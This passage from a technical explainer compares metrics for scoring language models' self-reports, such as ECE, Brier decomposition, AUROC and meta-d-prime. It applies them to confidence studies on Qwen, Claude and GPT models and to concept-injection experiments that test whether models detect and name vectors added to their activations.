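where p̄ₖ is the average report in bin k. Model A has an ECE of 0.475 and model B has a perfect 0. The formula contains nothing that corresponds to resolution, so a model can get the best possible value by stating its overall success rate every time.

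This favors reports near the base rate even when the alternative is clearly better. Suppose model A had said 70% and 10% instead of 95% and 80%, slightly exaggerating the difference between its 60% and 20% success rates. Its ECE would be 0.10, still worse than B's, but its Brier score would be 0.210, better than B's 0.240. A developer who chose models by ECE would pick B, even though its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check.

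*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) gives a similar example. One model always states a confidence of 90% and is right 90% of the time. Another is right 80% of the time, and states 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The first has an ECE of 0 and the second has an ECE of 0.16, although the second model's confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly. Here the second model has the better (lower) Brier score even before recalibration, 0.074 compared with 0.090.

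ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Merging two bins never raises it and can lower it, because overconfidence in one bin may cancel underconfidence in the other.

### Three confidence signals from five Qwen models

Ghosh and colleagues used Murphy's decomposition to compare three kinds of evidence about whether a model will answer correctly. They tested five of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Four were trained to follow instructions, and the fifth was the base version of the largest model. The questions came from six sets: facts about popular subjects, facts about obscure subjects, the difficult short-answer test SimpleQA, school arithmetic, easier competition mathematics, and harder competition mathematics. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set, or cells, had 500 questions, split into 300 for training, 100 for calibration and 100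 for testing.

The signals were:

- **Stated confidence.** The model picked one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and the researchers assigned each label a fixed probability.
- **A probe.** A linear classifier predicted from the activations at the end of the question whether ten sampled answers would differ more than was usual for that cell. It had no training in predicting whether an answer would be right.
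- **Agreement among sampled answers.** The researchers drew ten answers per question and measured how far they agreed in meaning.

Ghosh and colleagues wrote down five hypotheses and the rules for judging them before running the experiments. They checked 200 automatically graded answers by hand and agreed with 195 of the grades. In the other five cases, the grader had rejected a correct mathematical answer because of its formatting, so the measured success rates in mathematics are slightly too low.

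The results did not support the hypothesis that agreement would be the best calibrated signal, followed by the probe and then stated confidence. The pooled ECEs were 0.043 for agreement, 0.037 for the probe and 0.036 for stated confidence, and the 95% interval for the difference between best and worst ran from −0.016 to 0.027. These figures covered different questions because some signals were unavailable in many cells, so the researchers also compared the signals on the 842 test questions, from ten cells, that had all three.

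| Signal | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the lowest ECE but the highest Brier score, and only half the resolution of agreement. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly, so the uncertainty is 0.202 for every signal. Always stating 28% would score 0.202. Stated confidence improves on this by 15% and agreement by 28%, at about ten times the computing cost. (The three terms miss the Brier scores in the table by about 0.001 or less, which is what the bins leave over.)

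The differences in calibration are weaker evidence than they appear. With 842 questions and ten bins, perfectly calibrated reports could have an expected calibration error (ECE) of up to 0.003 by chance, and only the ECE for agreement is clearly higher. Using 10 bins instead of 15 lowers the probe's ECE by a third, almost to that of stated confidence.

### Which reports were already recalibrated

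Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated stated confidence and the probe's output separately in each cell, so the table does not show the models' original stated confidence. Agreement seems to have been recalibrated in the same way, since it differs from recalibrated stated confidence by only 0.006 on average. The low ECE of stated confidence is therefore evidence that the recalibration worked, not that the models' own reports were correct.

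Recalibration also explains why the reports lie so close to the base rate. If a label tells us little about success, its success rate will be close to the rate for the whole cell. In nine of the ten cells, recalibrated stated confidence never rose above 50%. This created a misleading result in another part of the study, which sorted answers by whether each signal was above or below 50%. Excessive caution seemed about ten times as common as unjustified certainty because stated confidence could hardly ever count as high.

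When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 raw reports. Even if all the other reports had been zero, the average would have been above 78%, although the models got only 28% of the matched questions right. When choosing between labels, the 7-billion-parameter base model used essentially two, "certain" and "no idea", so the researchers excluded its stated confidence. Without it, they could not test their hypothesis about how instruction training affects the match between stated confidence and the other signals.

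### Asking the same question in three formats

In a third format, the models could answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing. If the chance of being right is p, answering scores 3p − 2 points on average, which is better than passing when p is above two thirds. A model that really had 90% confidence should therefore always answer, but the models passed in 26.8% of the cases where they had stated 90% or more.

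Ghosh and colleagues had required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats, where 1 means that both formats put the questions in the same order. They found 0.13 between the number and the label, 0.25 between the label and the decision to answer, and −0.07 between the number and the decision to answer. The correlations are weak partly because a format with only two possible replies, or with mostly similar replies, can't rank the questions finely. This doesn't explain the negative correlation, which means that models were slightly more likely to decline to answer when they had stated a higher number. The formats therefore aren't slightly noisy measures of a single quantity called "the model's confidence", and a calibration curve for one may be useless for another.

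Probes began to predict disagreement at a depth of about 7% of the network for factual questions and 28% for reasoning questions. The preregistered test of this difference, at five depths, was borderline (p = 0.052 in an exact test), and a follow-up at 21 depths was clearer (p = 0.004). But in 9 of the 11 usable factual cells, a classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at that early depth. The early signal may therefore reflect the question and not be evidence of privileged access.

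### Pooling tasks of unequal difficulty

Over the whole test set, the rank correlation between raw stated confidence and raw probe output was only 0.086, but it rose to 0.83 after recalibration in each cell. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of this increase to differences in difficulty between cells, rather than to a common underlying confidence revealed by recalibration.

Suppose a model gets 80% right in one cell and 10% in another. Recalibration moves both signals to around 80% in the easy cell and around 10% in the hard one. The two signals will then be strongly correlated across the pooled questions, even if they are unrelated within each cell.

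Resolution can also be high just because some questions are easier than others. In the example where guesswork earned a Peirce score of 0.64, the model got 90 of 100 easy questions and 10 of 100 hard ones right. If it stated 90% confidence for every easy question and 10% for every hard one, its calibration error would be 0, its resolution 0.16 out of a possible 0.25, and its Brier score 0.09, which is very good. But its confidence would not show which ten easy questions it would get wrong. These reports could therefore help someone decide which kinds of task to give the model, but not find its errors within a task they already know.

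The resolution of 0.032 for stated confidence in the Qwen study comes from ten pooled cells, so part of it probably reflects differences between the cells. That would make stated confidence look better relative to agreement than it is. If, for example, 0.020 of each signal's resolution came from differences between cells, only 0.012 would remain for stated confidence and 0.044 for agreement. Agreement would then be almost four times as informative as stated confidence within cells, compared with twice as informative in the pooled data.

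One remedy is to score each cell separately. *Forecast verification* recommends such stratification if each subset is large enough, but each cell in the Qwen study had at most 100 test questions. With ten bins and a success rate of 28%, chance alone would produce a resolution of about 0.018 in a cell of 100 questions, so separate estimates would need either fewer bins or many more questions.

### Meta-d-prime

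Difficulty also complicates comparisons between models. Psychologists who study metacognition, the ability to judge one's own thinking, have long known that people seem better at recognising their errors when a task is easy. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish three properties:

- *Bias* is the general level of confidence.
- *Sensitivity* is how well confidence separates a person's right answers from their wrong ones.
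- *Efficiency* is sensitivity relative to performance on the task itself.

AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, measures sensitivity but also depends on performance. For example, suppose an ideal observer chooses between two equally likely options, has no bias toward either, and bases both answer and confidence on the same evidence. With a d-prime of 1, the observer is right 69% of the time and the AUROC of the confidence ratings is 0.66. With a d-prime of 2, the figures are 84% and 0.80. The observer uses all the evidence in both cases, so AUROC is higher in the second only because the evidence is better.

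Meta-d-prime corrects for this in four steps:

1. Calculate d-prime from the answers alone.
2. Work out the ROC curve that the confidence ratings of an ideal observer would have for every possible d-prime.
3. Find the d-prime whose curve best matches the actual ratings. This is meta-d-prime.
4. Divide it by the d-prime from step 1.

A model with a d-prime of 2 whose confidence has an AUROC of only 0.66 would have a meta-d-prime of 1 and a ratio of 0.5, where 1 is ideal. In Fleming and Lau's interpretation, the model lost half of the evidence available for its answer when it rated its confidence.

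Like d-prime, the method assumes equal bell curves. It also requires a choice between two options and assumes that the answer and the confidence draw on the same evidence. If more evidence arrives after the answer, the ratio can exceed 1. None of these conditions is guaranteed to hold for a language model. The ratio also excludes bias, as d-prime does, so a model could have an ideal ratio while stating 99% confidence for all its wrong answers and 100% for its right ones.

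Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. Each model judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from it. Each task had 10,000 to 20,000 sentences, and the models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings reflected much of the available evidence but never all of it. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC varied with d-prime across tasks while the ratio stayed roughly constant. Mistral had a higher ratio on speech and writing than DeepSeek had on positive and negative sentences, but a lower AUROC.

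Most questions that people ask a language model do not have just two possible answers. Cacioli argues that meta-d-prime is undefined for open questions because they offer no two-way choice from which to calculate d-prime. If "right" and "wrong" are used as the two options, d-prime and meta-d-prime are calculated from the same table, so their ratio is near 1 almost regardless of the data. Cacioli instead divides the mutual information between confidence and correctness by the uncertainty about correctness, the same calculation that gave 13% for model A.

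Among four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this share ranged from 15% to 30% on the TriviaQA quiz. These figures illustrate how useful resolution is, although Cacioli measured confidence by token probabilities, not self-reports. Gemma-2 had the highest accuracy and the least informative confidence. Keeping only the more confident half of its answers raised its accuracy from 63% to 80%, while the same selection raised a base Llama model's accuracy from 48% to 74%.

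An earlier version of the study found that less accurate models had more informative confidence. That result disappeared when Cacioli found that the automatic grader had rejected many correct answers because they appeared in longer sentences. The wordiest model, Mistral, gained 13 percentage points of accuracy and fell from first to third place for informativeness. Errors in the ground truth can therefore distort measures of informativeness as badly as measures of correctness.

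The design of the scale also matters. *Rescaling confidence* (Dai, 2026) used meta-d-prime to compare confidence scales. Cacioli cites Dai's finding that more than 78% of replies on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers. The method has its longest record with human subjects. Rahnev (2025) reviewed that work in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* and concluded that no alternative clearly outperforms the ratio, although many criticisms of it are valid.

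### From early Claude-era research to frontier models

Modern research on this topic draws heavily on *Language models (mostly) know what they know*, by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). They found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when these were suitably formatted. For open questions, they had the model propose an answer and then measured the probability it gave to that answer being true. This also worked well, especially when the model first saw several of its own attempts. They then trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they knew it. These predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task but were less well calibrated there. Later studies have repeatedly found this same difference between informative and correct reports.

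Recent results vary widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, asking for an answer and the probability that it was correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25%.

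Scoring worse than that baseline doesn't show that a model is poorly calibrated. A model that got 60% right and always reported 60% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.24, worse than the guesser, because uncertainty is greater at 60% than at 25%. Flash-Lite's score does show some miscalibration, because perfectly calibrated reports can never score above 0.25.

The comparison with a human volunteer in the same study also changes once uncertainty is taken out. The volunteer scored 0.105, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini answered 82.7% correctly and would have scored 0.143 by stating that rate every time, so its confidence improved the score by 0.040. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly, and the improvement was 0.103. Much of this came from telling the types of question apart. The volunteer was right on 88% of the mathematical questions, 92% of the spatial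 ones, 56% of those about exact words in books and 28% of those that nobody could answer without having been there. Stating these four rates would alone give a resolution of 0.068. (The four rates average 66%, which doesn't match the reported 70.5%, but using 66% would only make the volunteer's improvement larger.)

Some newer models are close to calibrated on some tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points (Llama 4 Maverick), and that their confidence barely separated right from wrong answers. Of the models tested in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5's was 5.7 points too low. Both models' confidence also separated right from wrong answers better than that of any June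 model. Their Brier scores were 0.073 and 0.070, compared with 0.098 for the best June model.

GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse when answering questions with tools. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), its average confidence across 123 answers in the easier condition was 98.5%, but only 83% of the answers were right. In the condition with buried evidence, it stated confidence below 90% for only five of 123 answers. Four of those five were wrong, so its low confidence was informative, but 22 of the other 118 answers were also wrong. Claude Fable 5 stated a wider range of confidence levels and was better calibrated.

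The gap was far larger for open problems in mathematics. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and state a probability for each. The model made these forecasts on August 12, 2026, and worked on the conjectures until September 1. The researchers excluded eight that turned out to have been solved before the forecasts and five with faulty statements. The model resolved 9 of the remaining 87, or 10.3%, with proofs formalised in the proof checker Lean. Its average stated probability was 61.7%, which implies about 54 resolved conjectures.

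| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351. Grouping the forecasts by the rows of this table splits it into a calibration error of about 0.267, a resolution of 0.010 and an uncertainty of 0.093. Always saying 10% would have scored 0.093. Some of the overconfidence follows from the design, since a model that picks problems by its own estimates will tend to pick those whose chances it has overestimated. But the reports also seem to have been informative, since the AUROC was 0.71 and the 17 conjectures with a stated probability of at least 75% included four of the nine successes.

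The invented model A also has an AUROC of 0.71, but its resolution is four times as high. AUROC does not depend on how common success is, but resolution cannot exceed the uncertainty, which is small when success is rare. In *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, Delong and Wüthrich (2026) prefer Murphy's terms for comparing predictors. They build on an objection by the statistician David Hand, who showed that AUROC implicitly weighs errors differently for each classifier.

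The evidence that the model could rank the conjectures is moderate. With nine successes, an AUROC of 0.71 is only about two standard errors above 0.5, and chance alone would produce a resolution of about 0.004 with five bands. The successes were also not independent, because one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. Still, a mathematician with time for only a fifth of the list would have done better to start with the conjectures the model rated most likely to succeed than to choose at random. They should have expected about one success in four, though, rather than the four in five the model stated.

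## Injected concepts: detecting a change and misnaming it

In a concept injection experiment, a researcher adds a vector representing a known concept to a model's activations and asks the model whether it detects anything. The reply contains two reports, a yes or no about whether anything changed and a name for the concept. These reports need separate scores because several models detect changes fairly well but are bad at naming the concept.

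### How concept injection works

Each layer of a model adds its results to a running list of numbers for every token, which researchers call the residual stream. Lindsey changed this list in four steps:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about dust" and record the residual stream at one layer, at the last token before the reply.
2. Do the same for 100 unrelated words and subtract their average. The remaining vector roughly represents what is specific to dust.
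3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. Then ask: "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?"
4. While the model reads this question and writes its reply, add the vector to the residual stream at the same layer, multiplied by a strength of 1, 2, 4 or 8.

Sham trials leave out the last step. Lindsey used 50 concepts and ran 50 injected trials for each combination of model, layer and strength.

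Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, reported detecting something, and then named the concept or something close to it. If the concept appeared before the report of detection, the trial failed, because the model could have based its report on an odd word in its own text. In one such case, Opus 4.1 denied detecting a thought, wrote that its state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", called this strange, and changed its answer to "yes".

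The grading also excludes replies that an attentive reader would find useful. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. The denial was wrong, but the remark about the ocean revealed the concept. At high strengths, the whole reply was about the injected concept. With "vegetables", for example, the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

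### Results for the Claude models

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model. Lindsey reports no false alarms in 100 sham trials for the production models (those Anthropic offers to customers). The results below are scaled to 100 injected trials.

| Reply | Injected | Sham |
|---|---|---|
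| "Yes", then the right name | 20 | 0 |
| Anything else | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The model is right in 120 of 200 trials, or 60%, compared with 50% for a model that always says "no". The Peirce score is 0.20. Every "yes" in the table is true, so a "yes" is strong evidence of an injection. A "no" lowers the chance of an injection only from 50% to 44%, because 80 of the 180 trials without a successful report were injected. The mutual information between reply and truth is about 0.11 bits, out of a possible 1 bit.

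The 20% could be too low or too high. "Anything else" includes "yes" replies with a wrong name, which were right that something had changed, so the hit rate for "yes" alone may be higher. But 10 successes in 50 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 10% to 34%, and picking the best of many settings tends to favour those that did well by chance.

Asking a different question produced a similar Peirce score but a very different mix of errors. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. The Peirce score is 0.22, but if injected and sham trials were equally common, only 68% of the "yes" answers would be true. Lindsey found signs of introspective awareness in two of the 50 replies.

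Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" variants of the models, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals. Some of them often claimed to detect thoughts in sham trials, although the variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 still had clearly more hits than false alarms. Base models, which have not been trained as assistants, also raised many false alarms, and none had more hits than false alarms.

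Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, give figures for a base model in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They tested the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open-weight model, using 500 concepts.

| Gemma 3 27B | "Yes" when injected | "Yes" in sham trials | Peirce score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% | −0.03 to −0.01 |
| Trained as an assistant | 38.2% | 0% | 0.38 |

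The base model answers "yes" to slightly more injections than the assistant does. But it answers "yes" just as often when nothing has been injected, so its "yes" gives practically no information about whether an injection occurred.

### What zero false alarms can rule out

Seeing no false alarms does not mean that the false alarm rate is zero. If the true rate is F, the chance of seeing none in n independent sham trials is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for F gives the usual 95% upper bound:

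F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

The bound is 9.5% for 30 sham trials, 5.8% for 50 and 3.0% for 100. A model with a false alarm rate of 1% would produce no false alarms in 100 sham trials 37% of the time, so Lindsey's result is compatible with that rate.

This hardly matters in the laboratory. When half of the trials are injected, a hit rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 1% mean that 95% of "yes" answers are true. But suppose someone used the question to look for tampering that affects 1 conversation in 1,000. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 would be affected and the model would report 20 of them.

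| False alarm rate | False "yes" answers | Share of "yes" answers that are true | Sham trials without an error needed to rule the rate out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 20 | 50% | 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 17% | 3,000 |
| 1% | 999 | 2% | 300 |
| 3% | 2,997 | 0.7% | 100 |

Even at a false alarm rate of 1%, a "yes" would still raise the chance of tampering from 0.1% to 2%.

The bounds also assume that the sham trials are a random sample of the situations in which someone will ask the question, but the trials repeat nearly the same prompt. Macar and colleagues saw no false alarms in trials numbered 1 to 10. But they found that writing "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma report an injected thought about apples, which more repetitions of trials 1 to 10 would not have revealed.

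### A "yes" followed by "apple"

Apples also came up in the largest test of how well models name what they detect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest open-weight models, using Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 other nouns. It injected each one at 15 layers of Qwen and 8 layers of Llama, at several strengths. Neither model falsely reported an injection in the sham trials, of which there were 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

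| Model | Said "yes", worst layer | Said "yes", best layer | Named the concept, worst layer | Named the concept, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% (layer 80) | 53.9% (layer 30) | 1.3% (layer 80) | 13.9% (layer 70) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% (layer 70) | 31.7% (layer 30) | 0.7% (layer 80) | 12.9% (layer 30) |

These percentages leave out garbled and off-topic replies, which Lindsey counted as failures, so they look better than they would under Lindsey's rules. Qwen's "yes" was still informative at its best layer. Even if the true false alarm rate were 9.5%, the upper limit consistent with the 30 sham trials, the Peirce score would be 0.44.

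Qwen gave a specific wrong name for the injected concept 4,733 times. In 3,542 of these cases (74.8%), the name was "apple", which was not one of the 821 injected concepts. "Dog" came next, at 6.0%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong name, at 21.3%.

If a model says "apple" whichever concept is injected, its answer gives no information about the concept. The reply "Yes, I detect a thought about an apple" is then informative about whether something changed, but not about what the change was. When the injected concept is something other than an apple, the reply correctly reports a change but names the wrong concept.

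Lederman and Mahowald could only partly explain the preference for "apple". Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when prompted to name a word, but only 2.4% when prompted to pick a random word. Llama almost never produces "apple" for either prompt, yet "apple" was still its most common wrong answer when they injected a different concept.

They also argue that if the models had access to the content of the injection, their wrong guesses would tend to resemble the injected concept, and they do not. The grading rule weakens this argument. The grader was told to accept anything in the same semantic neighbourhood as correct, so most guesses that resembled the concept were not counted as wrong. But the rule can't explain why three quarters of the guesses still marked wrong were the same word.

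Nor were the names useless overall. A random guess among 821 concepts would be right about 0.1% of the time, and Qwen was right in up to 13.9% of replies. But this may be what Ferrara calls first-order leakage, since the vector itself makes the word more likely. Three further experiments suggest that detection and naming work differently:

- When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen said "yes" about as often as before. It mentioned the concept much less often if the injection was at layers 50 to 90, though not at layers 20 to 40.
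- When they put the concept word into an earlier turn of the conversation, in place of the model's "Ok", correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4. Sham trials still produced no false alarms.
- Wrong names came about 12 words into Qwen's reply. Right names came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words for injections at layer 35, as if the vector needed time to push the model away from "apple".

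Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly but lack reliable access to its content, so they guess what it is. They compare this with an account of human introspection by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people invent explanations for their behaviour after the fact. Lindsey's results with random vectors are consistent with this conclusion. The vectors led Opus 4.1 to report a thought in 9 of 100 trials, but only at a high strength, and the words it claimed to notice, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern.

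### Does injection just make models say "yes"?

Injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question, so Lindsey tested 20 questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Injecting the same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often. Lederman and Mahowald found much the same with Qwen. Of the 18 questions to which it normally said "no", 17 stayed below 3% "yes" under injection. The other question, whether it had a special interest in fruits, rose to 22.7%.

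Questions closer to the original one cast more doubt on Qwen's self-reports. The researchers still told Qwen that something would happen on half of the trials, but changed what it was. With injections at layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen said in 29% of replies that it had hands it could feel, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The researchers also showed Qwen a conversation between a researcher and another model and asked whether that model had received an injection. Qwen had no evidence about the other model, but at many layers it said "yes" as often as it did about itself.

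Lederman and Mahowald accept that the models' reports at those layers are probably not introspective. They reply that at other layers, including layer 30, no control question drew as many "yes" answers as the question about the model's own state. They take the difference as evidence of introspection in addition to the bias.

An earlier version of the paper made a stronger claim, which the researchers have since withdrawn. It treated the gap between Qwen's answers about itself and its answers about another model as a sign of "direct access" to its own state. But the question about the other model came in a much longer prompt. When the researchers asked about Qwen itself in an equally long prompt, detection at the early layers fell to a similar level. When they asked about another model in a short prompt, "yes" answers became far more common, though often still less common than for Qwen itself.

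The objection affects what a "yes" means more than whether it is informative. Qwen never said "yes" to the cow question in sham trials, so a "yes" is good evidence that someone has changed its activations. As a test for injection, the cow question has a Peirce score of 0.16, not far below Claude Opus 4.1's 0.20 on the proper question. But nobody would say that Qwen was reporting its internal state, so an informative "yes" alone can't show that a model has detected anything.

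### Flattened odds and mismatched concepts

Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, proposes a more specific mechanism, in which injection flattens the odds between "yes" and "no". Before a model picks a token, it computes a raw score, or logit, for each candidate. If L is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", and we ignore other tokens, the probability of "yes" is

P("yes") = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

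In Sridharan's account, injection moves L towards zero, where "yes" and "no" are equally likely. A model that would normally answer "no" then answers "yes" more often, without having detected anything. After it answers "yes", the still-active vector leads it to name the concept.

This would also explain why questions about plain facts seem unaffected. Suppose an injection raises L by 5. If L starts at −10, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.7%, which hardly anyone would notice. If L starts at −3, it rises from 5% to 88%. Counting "yes" answers, as Lindsey did, can therefore miss an equally large shift in L on the control questions.

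Sridharan measured L directly in 14 open-weight models, using 50 concepts, and subtracted the shift in L on factual questions from the shift on the detection question. The average difference was 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.16. But the differences for individual models ranged from −2.83 to +4.14, so the average is a poor guide to any single model. Across questions, the shift depended mostly on L's starting value, as the flattening account predicts.

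In the mismatched-concept test, Sridharan told each model that the researcher may have injected a thought about oceans and asked whether it detected one. Sridharan then injected either "oceans" or a very different concept, such as "masquerades". A model that could identify the injected concept should be much more likely to answer "yes" when that concept matches the question. None of the 14 models showed a significant difference between the two cases.

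Sridharan concludes that the models do not represent the injected state as a thought about oceans. The test supports this, so a "yes" to the question about oceans is uninformative about oceans. But a model that detects anomalies without identifying their content, as Lederman and Mahowald describe, would also answer "yes" for both concepts. The test doesn't distinguish such a model from one whose odds have merely become flatter.

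Reversing the question, so that the model has to say whether the trial was a sham, separates these possibilities better. Detection should push the model towards "no". Flattening should too if the model would otherwise say "yes", but it should then have the same effect on questions like "Is the Earth round?". Qwen3-235B moved towards "no" on both kinds of question, while a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model did so only on the question about the trial. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model became more likely to say that nothing had happened.

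Flattening alone can't raise the probability of "yes" above 50%, because it only moves L towards zero. Yet Gemma 3 27B said "yes" in at least 90% of trials for 55 of the 500 concepts that Macar and colleagues tested. For at least those concepts, something else must have moved L past zero.

A commenter on Sridharan's post objected that the injection stayed on while the models answered, which adds noise and makes the models more likely to say the concept word. In the commenter's own experiments, the injection stops before the model replies, so a correct name can't come from a vector that is still active. Sridharan did not test the Claude models in Lindsey's study and doesn't claim that models are unable to introspect.

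Asking the model where the change happened avoids the bias towards "yes". In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues injected a vector at one of ten marked tokens, or at none, and had the model pick the position or "none". They read the answer from the logits of the first token, so they didn't need a grader, and averaged the results over six ways of labelling the positions.

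| Model | Right position when injected | "None" in sham trials | Minimum Peirce score for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% | 0.07 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% | 0.54 |

Random guessing would pick the right position 10% of the time. A general tendency to report a change would not help a model pick the right position, so these answers carry information about where the injection took place. The last column subtracts false alarms from correct positions. The result is a minimum because answers that name the wrong position also count as detections.

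False alarms were common here, unlike in the yes/no experiments. When the researchers labelled the positions with digits in shuffled order, Llama chose "none" in only 13% of sham trials. They had also kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best, so the figures for ordinary concepts would be lower.

### Sensitivity and willingness to say "yes"

An average detection rate can hide large differences between concepts. Macar and colleagues ran 100 trials for each of their 500 concepts on Gemma, with injections at layer 37 of 62. The mean detection rate was 38.2% and the median 30.0%. Gemma detected "garlic" every time and "trees" in 97% of trials, but it never detected 63 of the concepts, including "silk", "mirrors" and "irony".

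A "no" is therefore more informative for some concepts than for others. If half of the trials are injected, a "no" lowers the chance of an injection from 50% to 38% on average. It would lower the chance to 3% if "trees" were the only concept used, but would leave it at 50% if "silk" were. A user who doesn't know which concept to expect has to rely on the 38% average.

A low detection rate can mean that the model has little evidence of a change, or that it has the evidence but tends not to say "yes". Macar and colleagues investigated the second possibility, since developers often train models to deny having thoughts or feelings. They compared Gemma's activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, and removed that direction from the activations. They then injected concepts at a strength of 2.

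| Gemma 3 27B, strength 2 | Original | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| False alarm rate | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| Detected and named | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Peirce score | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Share correct, half of trials injected | 55% | 78% |

By the Peirce score, the altered model's answers are about five times as informative as the original's. A greater willingness to say "yes" could account for the whole improvement, with no change in sensitivity (d-prime). The altered model has a d-prime of 1.81. If the original model had the same d-prime, its hit rate of 10.8% would imply a false alarm rate of 0.12%, and an experiment of ordinary size would usually record no false alarms. Ruling out this explanation would take about 2,600 sham trials of the original model without a single false alarm. The calculation is rough, because it assumes bell curves of equal width and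 Gemma's detection rates vary so much between concepts.

Other experiments in the study suggest that Gemma can report more injections than it normally does. The researchers trained a single vector, added to the activations at all times, to make the model report injections. On 100 concepts not used in training, it raised the hit rate by 75 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept by 55, with no false alarms. They attribute these gains mainly to a more assertive style of reporting. In a separate test with five models, fine-tuning on answers that affirm some functional counterpart of inner states raised hit rates and kept false alarms near zero. Fine-tuning on emotional language raised hit rates but also sharply raised false alarms, making the models' "yes" answers less selective.

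Macar and colleagues found components in Gemma that promote the answer "no" by default, and many others that suppress those components after an injection. When the researchers set the default-"no" components back to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The same intervention reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2% when they started the reply with a claim of detection and let the model finish the sentence. Most of the information about the concept was therefore still available after the model had largely stopped reporting a change.

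## Signals that the model's answer hides or reverses

When a model answers "no" after an injection, the injection may have left no trace, left a trace that doesn't affect the answer, or made "no" more likely. The share of correct answers can't distinguish these cases. Researchers need a measure that ignores the literal meaning of the answers, and they often need to examine something other than the answer.

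### Mutual information

Mutual information measures any dependence between the truth X and the report Y, in bits:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum runs over every pair of a truth x and a report y. p(x, y) is how often the two occur together, and p(x) p(y) is how often they would occur together if they were unrelated. In that case, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0 and the total is 0 bits. The maximum is the uncertainty about the truth, which is log₂ k bits for k equally likely possibilities.

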